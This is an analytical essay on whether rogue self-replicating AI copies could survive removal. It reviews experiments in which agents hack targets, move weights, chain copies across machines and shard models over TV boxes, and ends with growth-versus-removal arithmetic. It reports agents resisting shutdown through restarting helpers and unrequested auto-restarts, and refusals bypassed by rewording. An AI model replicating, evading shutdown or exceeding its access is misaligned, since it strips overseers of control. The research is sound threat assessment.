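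Of Rohlf's claims, the one about training holds up best. He thought honest work would pay for a copy to keep running and perhaps to *fine-tune* itself, which means adjusting an existing model with a little more training. He doubted that it would pay for training a new model, although he thought a steady income from ransomware might. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The population size that METR's authors disagreed about is therefore at the bottom of the training range, even if the copies could make all their chips work together.

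### Survival and dangerous scale

In the main reply to Segerie, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, argued that rogue copies would live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting attempts to find them. To remain important, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. Growth would make them harder to conceal, because a population spending large sums would have to deceive the police and everyone else it dealt with. Ngo accepted that stopping the copies' crimes might be difficult, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them paying for computing power. He was more worried about the millions of AI models that people would deliberately assign to sensitive tasks.

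Wijk accepted much of this. He did not expect rogue copies to obtain 5 per cent of the world's GPUs, or as many as a well-funded legitimate company. He thought the world could deny them most of the supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers became more careful about who received new and better chips. A growing share of their hardware would then be old. He defended only the claim that roughly human-level rogue AIs "might be difficult to fully shut down", even if the world made a concerted effort.

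Ngo and Wijk disagreed less than it first appears, because Ngo mostly argued that rogue copies would not grow powerful, and Wijk that some would survive. Both can be right about a population confined to 0.03 per cent of the world's AI chips, which would be marginal in the AI industry but still consist of 5,000 copies to find. Hardware requirements are a strong argument against growth, which requires more and more hardware that is expensive and in demand. They are a weaker argument against survival, which may take only a few machines, and removal is complete only if no copies survive.

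The growth of the industry since 2024 has sharpened this difference. The total stock of accelerators is much larger, so a rogue population of fixed size now has a smaller share of it, as Wijk predicted. But there are also more machines to search, and a copy needs a certain amount of memory and speed, not a share of the world's supply. Barnett makes a similar point about governments that want to track chips, arguing that even if most chips are easy to find, the important figure is the absolute number that are not.

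A small population of rogue copies might still matter if the leading AI companies stopped advancing. Another participant in the exchange with Ngo suggested that governments might one day want to slow AI development, and that rogue copies able to improve themselves could then catch up. This person roughly guessed that the copies might make such a slowdown 20 per cent less likely to succeed. Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate a major slowdown could also restrict the copies severely. The other participant agreed that this would reduce the danger, but thought that cutting off every rogue agent might be considerably harder than slowing the companies, whose employees and offices make them easier to find.

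Even without a slowdown, the damage that rogue copies could do depends on more than their number. Five thousand copies running email fraud would be a serious criminal enterprise but no threat to civilisation. Wijk thought a takeover, or even significant damage, would probably require much greater abilities, many more resources, or AI systems already in use in key parts of the military. He did not see "somewhat dumb" agents copying themselves into a disaster as a main threat to focus on.

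METR gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats, and Wijk's comments suggest this was because an AI system able to do great harm after escaping would probably be dangerous before it escaped. AI companies seem to have moved in the same direction. Air and colleagues note that *past* versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that required safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a more recent METR report on rogue deployments inside AI companies. In that scenario, an AI agent runs copies of itself without permission on its developer's computers, so it doesn't need to earn money, buy chips or find space for them.

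## Laboratory experiments on data-centre accelerators

Every scenario for a rogue population assumes that an AI agent can get a working copy of itself running on a new machine. Researchers have tested this in laboratories since 2024. In most experiments they supplied the new machine with a data-centre accelerator, so they tested whether an agent can use such hardware more than whether it could find any.

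### Early tests of copying

In the first experiments, which did not involve hacking, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave agents a command line and told them to replicate themselves. According to *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, an article on the Czech technology site Živě.cz, an agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and one running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90 per cent. Once, an agent tried to fix a fault by restarting the computer, which shut down the agent itself.

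The Fudan team then extended the test to 32 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 123 billion parameters, giving each model ten trials (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The agent started in one container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and used a passkey from the researchers to obtain a second. It then had to transfer its weights and harness, install missing software and start the copy, within 40 minutes for most of the smaller models and two hours for the larger ones. A trial succeeded only if the copy was running and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two, with 32 billion and 123 billion parameters, succeeded in seven of their ten trials, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in three.

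The second container always came with an A800, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pan and colleagues say that a 14-billion-parameter model can run on a mid-range personal computer. This is plausible, since at 4 bits per parameter the model would take up about 7 gigabytes, but they did not test copying onto such a computer.

Their results help answer whether a model can still copy itself after quantisation, which the memory calculation left open. The 123-billion-parameter model would need 246 gigabytes at 16 bits, three times what the target's A800 could hold. A file name in the paper's logs contains "gptq", the name of a common quantisation method, so the team had evidently compressed the model to fit. It still copied itself in most trials. This is only partial evidence that a 27-billion-parameter model could do the same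 on a gaming card, because large models usually lose less from quantisation than small ones, and these agents didn't have to break into anything.

Pan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 72B on machines where they had removed essential software, let other programs occupy the network ports it needed, or left too little disk space for the weights. In successful runs the agent installed the software, shut down the competing programs and deleted files to make room. Disk space was the only hardware in short supply, and an agent can free some by deleting files, but it has no similar way to make up for a missing accelerator.

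Black and colleagues built *RepliBench* at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. It measures the separate skills that replication requires, without asking a model to do the whole job. The best of the seven models tested in 2025 scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. These scores are generous because a model needed to pass each task only once in ten attempts.

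The models were relatively good at obtaining computing power. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, choose a machine of the right size and pay in cryptocurrency. They did worse at setting up copies on the new machines and keeping long-term access to those machines. Every model also failed a simulated identity check, which required a selfie and a matching forged document. AISI concluded that rogue models would struggle to use the ordinary financial system without human help, but expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially as image generators got better.

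If renting an accelerator is one of the easier steps, the scarcity of accelerators may do less to stop a rogue copy than the difficulty of installing a model and keeping it running. But the researchers simulated the cloud services where they could, and the simulation did not include anyone investigating stolen payment cards or suspicious customers. According to AISI, a model that fails some of the component tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but passing them all would not prove that it can.

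### Breaking in and making a copy

The non-profit Palisade Research, where Air and colleagues work, tested hacking and copying together. In most runs, the attacking machine and its target were containers on the same server, with suitable accelerators available to both. The target ran a small web application with one deliberate, fairly easy flaw that led to a login for the whole machine. The agent had the target's address but no description of the flaw. It had to find the flaw, take control of the target, move the weights and harness across, and start the model.

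Air and colleagues counted a run as successful when the new copy answered requests. The table shows the share of runs against the first target in which each model reached each stage, excluding runs where it refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took control of target | Moved the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
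| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% |

The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents could not reach their own weights, which were in their developers' data centres, so they installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The 81 per cent figure for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a strong agent can set up another developer's model, not what hardware a copy of Opus would need. But it is relevant to the idea that a large rogue model could leave a smaller one on machines that cannot hold the original.

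Refusals greatly affect some of these figures. The 122-billion-parameter model refused 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7 per cent of all runs. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 27 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 72 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 15 per cent. Refusals are a poor defence for open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can train them not to refuse. Air and colleagues found that rewording the request was sometimes enough to avoid a refusal.

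Qwen3.6-27B, on one A100, did better than the 122-billion-parameter model on two H100s. However, the numbers of runs were small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (roughly 22 to 47 per cent for the smaller model and 10 to 33 per cent for the larger one). The two models also used different harnesses. It is safer to conclude that the smaller model did about as well on half as many accelerators, which still seems to weaken the hardware argument.

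Most of the failures came after the break-in. GPT-5.1 took control of the target in 77 of 85 runs but never produced a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B moved its weights in 27 runs but got the model started in only 16. Every target already had an accelerator large enough for the model, so the difficulty was in using the hardware. An agent has to install the right software, match it to the chips and load a very large file without running out of memory or time. An ordinary worm has nothing comparable to do. A copy that needs an accelerator therefore faces two obstacles, reaching one and then getting it working.

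The second obstacle is shrinking quickly. The success rate rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A criminal could also prepare an installer in advance, so that the agent would only have to deal with whatever went wrong.

### Copies that make copies

To test whether a copy could attack another machine, Air and colleagues saved machines on which the 122-billion-parameter model had installed itself, then had the new copies attack a second target with a different flaw. They repeated the process with a third target. The copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9 per cent) against the second target and, excluding refusals, in 6 of 94 (6 per cent) against the third.

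The copies kept their hacking ability, taking control of their targets in 94 and 96 per cent of these runs, at least as often as the original. They mostly failed when handing the job over to a second agent, moving the weights or starting the model. The decline in the success rate from 19 to 9 to 6 per cent need not mean that copies deteriorate with each generation, because the targets also changed, and in chain runs a working copy also had to launch the next agent. If an agent had one attempt at each step, these rates would give a complete chain about once in a thousand tries, but a copy outside the laboratory could keep trying until someone removed it.

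The most realistic trial used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with an 80-gigabyte accelerator. Air and colleagues gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. The model broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a step. The researchers then ended the experiment, with the last copy still working. They report one complete chain but no success rate for full chains. If each step succeeded at the 33 per cent rate that this model achieved against the first target, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts.

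In this chain, the weights crossed the public internet with a tolerable delay, which removes one doubt about the other runs, where they only had to move between two containers on one server. But the agent never had to search for a suitable host, because the researchers had arranged the route. Each machine already had the address of the next, which had one easily exploited flaw and the right accelerator.

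The targets had no defences either. Jamieson O'Reilly, who made the objection about moving 100 gigabytes through a company network, described the test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely lead so directly to control of the whole machine. Live Science emphasised that the models also replicated because the researchers told them to and gave them the tools. That matters for estimating how likely an agent is to escape on its own, but removing the copies would be much the same whoever started them.

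The experiment shows that a self-copying agent can run on one data-centre accelerator. It does not estimate how often an agent could find such an accelerator. Because it left every copy undisturbed, it also does not show how hard removal would be.

### One model for many infected machines

In the experiments at Fudan and Palisade, each copy of the agent had its own copy of the model, so each needed its own accelerator. The worm that Guan and colleagues built does not need an accelerator for every copy, because copies on weaker machines use the model running on machines that have one.

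An infected machine without an accelerator works as follows:

1. The harness collects what it has learned about a target and sends it, as text, to a machine that is running the model.
2. The model sends back a plan or the next command.
3. The harness carries out the command and reports the result, and the exchange repeats, typically hundreds of times for each target.
4. Once the worm controls the target, it installs the harness there. If the target has a suitable accelerator, it tries to install the model too.

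If each request contained 10,000 tokens, or roughly 40 kilobytes of text, 500 requests would total 20 megabytes, about a six-thousandth of the 119-gigabyte file that the largest Qwen model had to transfer. The objection that a 100-gigabyte transfer would be conspicuous therefore applies only when the worm installs the model on another accelerator. The transfers on all its other targets would be closer in size to those of ordinary malware.

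Guan and colleagues tested the worm on a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. Five represented hosts with accelerators, and the rest had none. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, starting from one infected machine. The worm used an unnamed open-weight model from 2025, quantised to fit on one 80-gigabyte A100. This is further evidence that a quantised model can do the job, which here included breaking into machines.

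The worm correctly identified the target's weakness in 82 per cent of attempts. It gained full control in 44 per cent, and when it failed, the reason was usually that the model had written faulty attack code. Once it had control, it started a new copy of itself 88 per cent of the time. If a copy failed against one machine, it could move on and another copy could try that machine later, so the worm could keep spreading despite a modest success rate per attempt. By the end of the week, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines, and the longest chains ran to seven generations.

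The researchers got this result from a small model with the help of a harness that breaks the attack into short stages, reminds the model of what has already failed, and supplies technical information that a small model would not have learned. The harness also includes ready-made tools for installing the worm. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations underestimated small models by testing them with simpler harnesses. If they are right, better software can reduce the minimum hardware needed even when the models do not improve.

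### How far sharing weakens the hardware argument

A worm whose copies share a model needs some scarce hardware, but most of the machines it infects can be ordinary computers. The researchers had 30 accelerators for 15 simultaneous runs, or two for each network. Each network ended up with about 20 infected machines, so one accelerator was enough for about ten of them.

This changes estimates of how large a rogue population could become. The 10,000 H100s that METR's researchers argued over could run 5,000 copies of a model that needs two chips. At ten infected machines per accelerator, the same chips could direct about 100,000 machines, using a smaller model. The number could be higher still, because requests can wait when the chips are busy. In the experiment, an A100 could handle about three requests at once and an RTX PRO 6000 about six. A shortage of accelerators would slow the worm's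 attacks without reducing the number of machines it had already infected.

Even with two accelerators, the worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required so many requests to the model. Guan and colleagues expect faster chips and more efficient models to shorten this delay.

Sharing the model also creates a weakness that a worm with a model on every machine would not have. Machines without accelerators have to keep contacting the ones that run the model, so an investigator could follow those contacts from any infected computer to the machines running it. If defenders shut all of those down, the remaining machines would have no model to direct them and would have trouble capturing another accelerator.

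Guan and colleagues designed the worm to survive the loss of any one machine, with the remaining accelerators taking over its requests, but their main experiment didn't test this. They didn't have enough accelerators for every network, so the five machines standing in for accelerator hosts had none, and a shared pool outside the network ran the model. Newly infected machines sent requests back through earlier ones to the first infected machine, which forwarded them to the pool, so switching off that first machine would have cut every copy off from the model.

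The arrangement also leaves it unclear how much captured accelerators would speed up the worm. The number of infected machines grew at a roughly steady rate at first, then levelled off as the easy targets ran out. The spread may not have accelerated partly because the pool was a fixed size, so capturing an accelerator host added no computing power.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm control of machines with real accelerators and asked it to install the model. It succeeded in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts, compared with 93.8 per cent when it only had to start a copy that used the shared pool. Running a model on new hardware again added a source of failure, though Guan and colleagues think better preparation could remove much of the difference. Only in the four-machine chain did a worm break into a machine, install the model on its accelerator and use that model to continue the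 attack, and every machine in that chain had an accelerator. The case that would matter most in practice, a worm that gets its computing power from a few real accelerators in a network of mostly ordinary machines, remains untested.

It is also unclear how common such networks are. Five of the 33 hosts had accelerators, about 15 per cent, and the researchers offer no evidence that real companies have such a high share. They estimate from Nvidia's sales that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre accelerators in four years, but an ordinary office may have none. The worm would then depend on an accelerator elsewhere, as it did at the start of the simulated attack, when the model was supposedly running on machines the worm had captured earlier outside the company. A firm could cut off that access by blocking unfamiliar outgoing connections, but if it allows them, it could host the worm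 without owning an accelerator. Another way around the shortage is to run small models on the cheap devices themselves, as Anthropic tried with television boxes, according to The Straits Times.

The conditions were otherwise very favourable to the worm. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and could reach every other machine, and no security software was running. Guan and colleagues describe this as a test of the worm's reasoning, not of its ability to find rare targets or avoid detection. They withheld most of the harness's design, its tools and some detailed results to avoid helping anyone rebuild the worm, and they plan to share the code only with vetted researchers. This precaution is sensible but makes the results harder to check. The work was still under peer review when they released it.

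### Attempts to stop the copies

None of these studies set out to measure removal, although some researchers tried to stop individual agents. Pan and colleagues told one agent to prevent anyone from shutting it down. It set up a helper program, and when the researchers ended the agent's process, the helper started a new one. In two runs of the worm experiment, the agent arranged for its copies to restart automatically without being asked. Guan and colleagues removed these arrangements when they found them.

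Ordinary malware has used similar methods for decades. These methods work against an administrator who only closes the program, but not against one who disconnects the machine and reinstalls its software. An accelerator's owner can do both as easily as the owner of any other computer, and has more reason to because the chip is expensive.

The run that came closest to testing removal did so by accident. Guan and colleagues had mistakenly packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The agent found the passwords and shared them with the other copies, which spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy by hand but missed one. That copy still had the passwords, passed them on to new copies and started a second wave across the network. The researchers left this run out of their main results.

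The second wave supports the claim that removal has to be complete, at least when defenders leave the same weaknesses open. The researchers had not changed the passwords, which would have been the first step in a real clean-up, and had left the accelerators running. The surviving copy relied on the shared pool for its model, so switching off the pool would probably have stopped it from planning anything further, even though nobody knew where the copy was. If the model had been running on captured accelerators, the researchers would have had to find every one of them first.

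## Laboratory experiments on cheap, scattered devices

The Fudan and Palisade agents and the worm built by Guan and colleagues all relied on data-centre accelerators, which their owners can switch off. A rogue copy running on television boxes and old laptops would escape that control if many weak devices could together run a model strong enough to spread. Engineers have split models across volunteers' computers since 2022. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, tried the same with some of the cheapest devices on the market.

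### How several devices run one model

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers that represents the text so far, does arithmetic on it with its own weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The simplest way to shard a model is to give each device a few consecutive layers:

1. The first device turns the latest token into a list of numbers and applies its layers.
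2. It sends the result, usually a few kilobytes, to the second device, which applies the next layers and sends its own result on.
3. The last device works out the next token and returns it to the first, and the cycle begins again.

Each device needs enough memory only for its own layers. But no device can start on a token until the one before it has finished, so

**time per token = all the devices' computing times + all the delays between them**

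One slow device therefore holds up the whole chain, and a longer chain has more delays. The devices can work on several texts at once, like an assembly line, with the slowest device limiting the total output. This suits a service with many users better than an agent breaking into a computer, which needs the result of one command before it can write the next.

Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues released in 2022, showed that sharding works over the internet. Volunteers each ran a few layers of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on their own graphics cards. A chain of 14 servers in Europe and North America produced 0.83 tokens per second. Borzunov and colleagues also tested a chain of 12 simulated servers, where raising the round-trip time between machines from under 5 milliseconds to 100 cut the speed from 1.24 tokens per second to 0.57.

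Later systems used devices people have at home instead of volunteers' graphics cards. In 2025 Zonghang Li and colleagues published prima.cpp, which ran a 70-billion-parameter model on three home computers and a phone. The same year, an open-source program called Distributed Llama ran a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on four Raspberry Pi 5 boards, small hobbyist computers with 8 gigabytes of memory each.

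| System | Model | Devices | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2022 | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 servers on two continents | 0.83 |
| Petals, 2023 | Llama 2, 70 billion | Volunteers' graphics cards | up to 6 |
| prima.cpp, 2025 | Llama 3, 70 billion | Three home computers and a phone | 1.5 |
| Distributed Llama, 2025 | Qwen3, 30 billion (3 billion active) | Four Raspberry Pi 5 boards | 13 |
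| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Gemma 4, 26 billion (4 billion active) | Fifteen Android TV boxes | 0.39 |

The Raspberry Pi boards were 33 times as fast as the television boxes with a model of similar size. They have better processors, and Distributed Llama splits the work differently. It divides every layer among all the boards so that they compute at the same time, but they must exchange results about twice per layer. These exchanges add little delay on a wired home network. Between homes 50 milliseconds apart, they would add nearly 5 seconds per token for that model's 48 layers. Giving each device whole layers is slower in one room but loses far less speed when the devices are far apart.

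Home devices also go offline without warning. If each of 15 devices is available 95 per cent of the time, all 15 are available at once only 46 per cent of the time. Petals records what it sends to each server so that, if one goes offline, it can repeat the work on another server with the same layers. A rogue copy could do the same with two devices for every set of layers, which would raise its availability to about 96 per cent but double the number of devices it had to capture.

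### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, on the boxes. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, the model was too large for any single box because each had only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory. Each box therefore held two of the model's layers, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports. At 4 bits per parameter, two layers would take up about 0.9 gigabytes. A box with 4 gigabytes can hold that easily, but Tom's Hardware points out that this much memory is a luxury among cheap television boxes. A box with 1 gigabyte would have almost no room left for its operating system.

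At 0.39 tokens per second, each token took about 2.6 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per box, including the time to send the result on. Tom's Hardware says that the short delays on the boxes' local network helped the measured speed considerably. Moving the boxes into separate homes would likely add fifteen delays of 50 milliseconds, or 0.75 seconds per token, and reduce the speed by about a quarter, to 0.30 tokens per second. The loss would be greater if home routers blocked direct connections and the boxes had to communicate through a relay. Even so, the boxes are so slow that distance matters less to them than it did to the graphics cards in Petals.

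Tom's Hardware is only partly right that a sharded model would generate tremendous network traffic and be very easy to detect. A model of this size passes on perhaps 3,000 numbers per token, or about 6 kilobytes. At 0.39 tokens per second, each box would send a little over 2 kilobytes a second, less than a hundredth of what streaming a film to the same box uses. Delivering the weights takes more, but 0.9 gigabytes is still less than many films. An internet provider looking for high volume would probably miss both. The pattern of the traffic is more revealing, because a television box has no ordinary reason to exchange small messages with strangers' boxes day and night.

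A model small enough for one device would avoid all this, but such models are still weak. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one evening's test of one model, but breaking into a computer requires hundreds of steps, and a model that makes mistakes like this would soon go wrong.

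### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

Zhou and Freeman divide replication into five steps, which are listed on volny.centrum.cz. The agent finds a target, gains the ability to run programs on it, transfers the weights and harness, starts the model there, and repeats the process from the new machine. Starting the model caused many of the failures in Air and colleagues' experiments, and Zhou and Freeman tested that step separately.

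Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware it was tested on. The nine included Nvidia's small Jetson Nano boards, Apple computers, servers with Intel Xeon processors, a gaming PC, a Google TPU (Google's own AI accelerator) and AMD's MI300X, according to Tom's Hardware. Each needs different software, so the result is good evidence that a small model can adapt to a machine that nobody prepared for it. It is weaker evidence of reliability, since the model could fail repeatedly on a type of hardware and still get it working once. The model succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts without help, and in as many as 84 per cent with notes from earlier copies, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*.

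Conventional malware can also run on many kinds of device, but only after someone has adapted it to them. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a 2017 study of the Mirai botnet, explains in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Mirai infected routers and cameras with several types of chip. Its creators had to prepare a version for each type. The new possibility is that a model could do this work itself, although Bailey doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly.

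A rogue AI copy's ability to work out how to run on whatever device it finds matters more for removal than how fast the devices are. A whole category of device is sometimes safe from ordinary malware because the malware's author never wrote a version for it. Defenders would lose that protection against a copy that can adapt itself to new devices.

### One large model and eight emulated devices

In the other main experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested the whole sequence on eight machines in Google's cloud, each running a program that imitates an Android device. A firewall kept the agents off the internet. The researchers started an agent on one machine and let it spread through a debugging connection that required no password. On each new machine, the agent had to transfer its files and start a model.

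GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter open-weight model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but could not make good use of this option. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

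GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were far too small for it. Instead of copying itself, it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, on each device. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights would fill the entire memory of 93 television boxes with 4 gigabytes each. The experiment therefore resembles a hosted-model replicator more than a weight-based one. The agent moved from device to device, but its decisions came from GLM-5.2, not from the Llama models it left behind, so switching off the server would have stopped the spread.

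No small model has yet completed the cycle alone. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." According to La Nouvelle Tribune, they say the smallest model that can copy itself from start to finish is still too large for cheap devices to run. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate.

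Air and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model did copy itself, even though it is almost the same size as the Gemma model that ran on the boxes. But it had a fast accelerator on every machine, and its harness and targets were different. Nobody has run both tests on the same model. The floor may depend on the harness and the type of target as much as on the model's size. If so, a better harness could close the gap before the models improve.

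Several critics objected to the word "self-replicating". Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments contained no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered them to succeed. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (Dispute Index, 2026) collects his response and others. Kurtzer is right that there was no hacking, since the connections required no password, and Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. He is also right that no model reproduced itself. His claim that the experiments showed no agency is harder to accept, because GLM-5.2 worked through a long sequence of steps that the smaller models could not complete.

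Volny.centrum.cz reports that researchers at the security company Synthient found that some cheap television boxes leave the factory with the same kind of open connection that the test used. The Kimwolf botnet took over large numbers of boxes like these. For these boxes, at least, gaining access can be nearly as easy in practice as it was in the test, though an attacker still has to reach a box that is usually behind a home router.

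### Days for each new device

Zhou and Freeman estimated, rather than measured, how long a model running on television boxes would take to set up a copy. They based the estimates on the number of tokens models used in the set-up tests and the speed of inference on the boxes. Tom's Hardware reports estimates of 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B.

At 0.39 tokens per second, a model would produce about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 71 to 150 hours. At 50 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for an accelerator, it would produce the same amount in 33 to 70 minutes. The estimate is plausible because each replication took a similar time, 30 to 60 minutes, in the experiments by Air and colleagues. The television boxes would do roughly the same work about a hundred times more slowly. Delays between separate homes would lengthen the Gemma range to about 92 to 194 hours.

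These times cover only the set-up. Guan and colleagues' worm typically needed hundreds of exchanges with its model to break into each target. If it took 500 exchanges and the model wrote 200 tokens each time, the break-in would take another 71 hours on the boxes, not counting the time to read the results. A copy could save most of this time by using a conventional program to exploit a known weakness, but it would then depend on unpatched flaws, as any other worm does.

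Tom's Hardware contrasts these delays with conventional malware, which can start running within seconds on a device its author prepared for. It calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each. That is the correct total for the work, but the spread could take far less time because every new copy can make more copies. If the number of copies doubled every 28 hours, one copy would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days.

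Sharding makes growth slower than that, because each new copy of the Gemma model needs 15 more boxes. If the model had to work out the set-up from scratch on every box, at 71 hours each, one new copy would take 44 days, and the 17 doublings from one copy to about 131,000 would take two years. But many boxes are alike. If the model saved the commands that worked on the first box and ran them on the other 14, a new copy might take little more than 71 hours, and the same growth about 50 days.

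All of these figures are minimum times, because they assume that every attempt succeeds and that there is always another vulnerable device to find. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, which requires the copies to reuse what they have worked out. Whether that rate could last would depend on how quickly owners and internet providers cleaned the infected devices.

### What two million boxes would add up to

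To show how large such a population might become, Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf as a model. It infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them Android television boxes. Kimwolf was ordinary malware and ran no AI model, but its size shows how many poorly secured devices one operation can capture. The calculation is:

- 2,000,000 devices ÷ 15 devices per copy = about 133,000 copies
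- 133,000 copies × 0.39 tokens per second = about 52,000 tokens per second
- 52,000 tokens per second = the output of about 40 H100s, at 1,300 tokens per second each

Volny.centrum.cz says the fleet could equal at most 40 H100s. The number of devices is reasonably secure, since Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* cites a 2025 count of more than 1.8 million, which would give 120,000 copies and the equivalent of 36 H100s. It is less certain that every device could hold its share of the model, because many have less memory than the ones in the test. But the total could be higher if 0.39 tokens per second was the speed for a single text, because each device would then have been idle most of the time, and a chain working on several texts at once would produce more.

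Tom's Hardware finds the result unimpressive because two million devices would have to stay infected and working for months, and would still produce less output than a few server blades of older accelerators. Rental prices support this criticism. At $2.95 an hour each, 40 H100s cost about $86,000 a month, or roughly $1 million a year, and provide about one part in 775,000 of the world's AI computing power. A criminal who wanted computing power would do better to steal money and rent it, and rogue AI copies running on television boxes would have very little chance of keeping up with the AI industry.

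Computing power is a poor measure of how hard the copies would be to remove. Forty H100s fit in five servers, which a technician could unplug in a few minutes. The same capacity spread over two million homes would involve many countries, many internet providers and owners most of whom don't know they have a problem. Zhou and Freeman argue that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off. The weak hardware limits each copy to about one word every three seconds, but it doesn't make the copies easier to find.

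Zhou and Freeman also anticipate the criticism that television boxes are too slow. They note that a real replicator could use other hardware, run different models on different devices, and leave many infected machines without a model. Tom's Hardware replies that these possibilities complicate the comparison too much for it to be useful. But the possibilities deserve more attention because they change which machines defenders would have to find.

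The copies would run much faster on a mix of television boxes and gaming computers. A gaming card with enough memory can run a model like Gemma4-26B-A4B at 39 tokens per second or more, which equals the output of 1,500 television boxes, so the gaming computers would do nearly all the computation. Several million of them could hold a model of this size, and they are in private homes, where no cloud company can inspect them. This is a more serious threat than a network of television boxes, but defenders would have fewer machines to look for, and a gaming computer's owner is likely to notice when the card is running at full load.

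Guan and colleagues' worm left most machines without a model, which also narrows the search, because the weaker devices have to keep contacting the few machines that run one. The more a replicator relies on a few good machines instead of many poor ones, therefore, the faster it can be, but the easier it is to switch off.

Tom's Hardware is more concerned about a hybrid, in which conventional code does the routine work and calls a model only when it encounters something unexpected. Bailey similarly expects AI to change who does the work of building botnets and how much it costs, but not what botnets do. A hybrid could tolerate very slow inference, since it would need the model only once for each new kind of device and could then spread the solution as ordinary code. If defenders found and cleared every machine running the model, the hybrid could no longer learn to infect new kinds of devices,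 but its ordinary code would keep infecting the kinds it already could.

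## Population arithmetic: when removal outruns copying

A copy that needs days to reproduce may be gone before it finishes, because people restart, unplug and replace their devices, and some internet providers disconnect infected customers. If nobody removed it, even a slow replicator could take over millions of devices.

### A model of growth and removal

Suppose that each copy makes new copies at an average rate of *b* per day, and that owners, defenders or accidents remove each copy at an average rate of *r* per day. A population that starts with N₀ copies will, after *t* days, number

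**N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − r) × t)**

The population grows if *b* is larger than *r* and shrinks if it is smaller. Dividing one rate by the other gives the reproduction number, which epidemiologists also use for diseases. It is the average number of new copies that one copy makes in its lifetime:

**R = b ÷ r = mean lifetime of a copy ÷ time to make a copy**

The population grows only if R is above 1. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) similarly reports that a slow AI network could keep growing if compromised devices infected enough additional machines.

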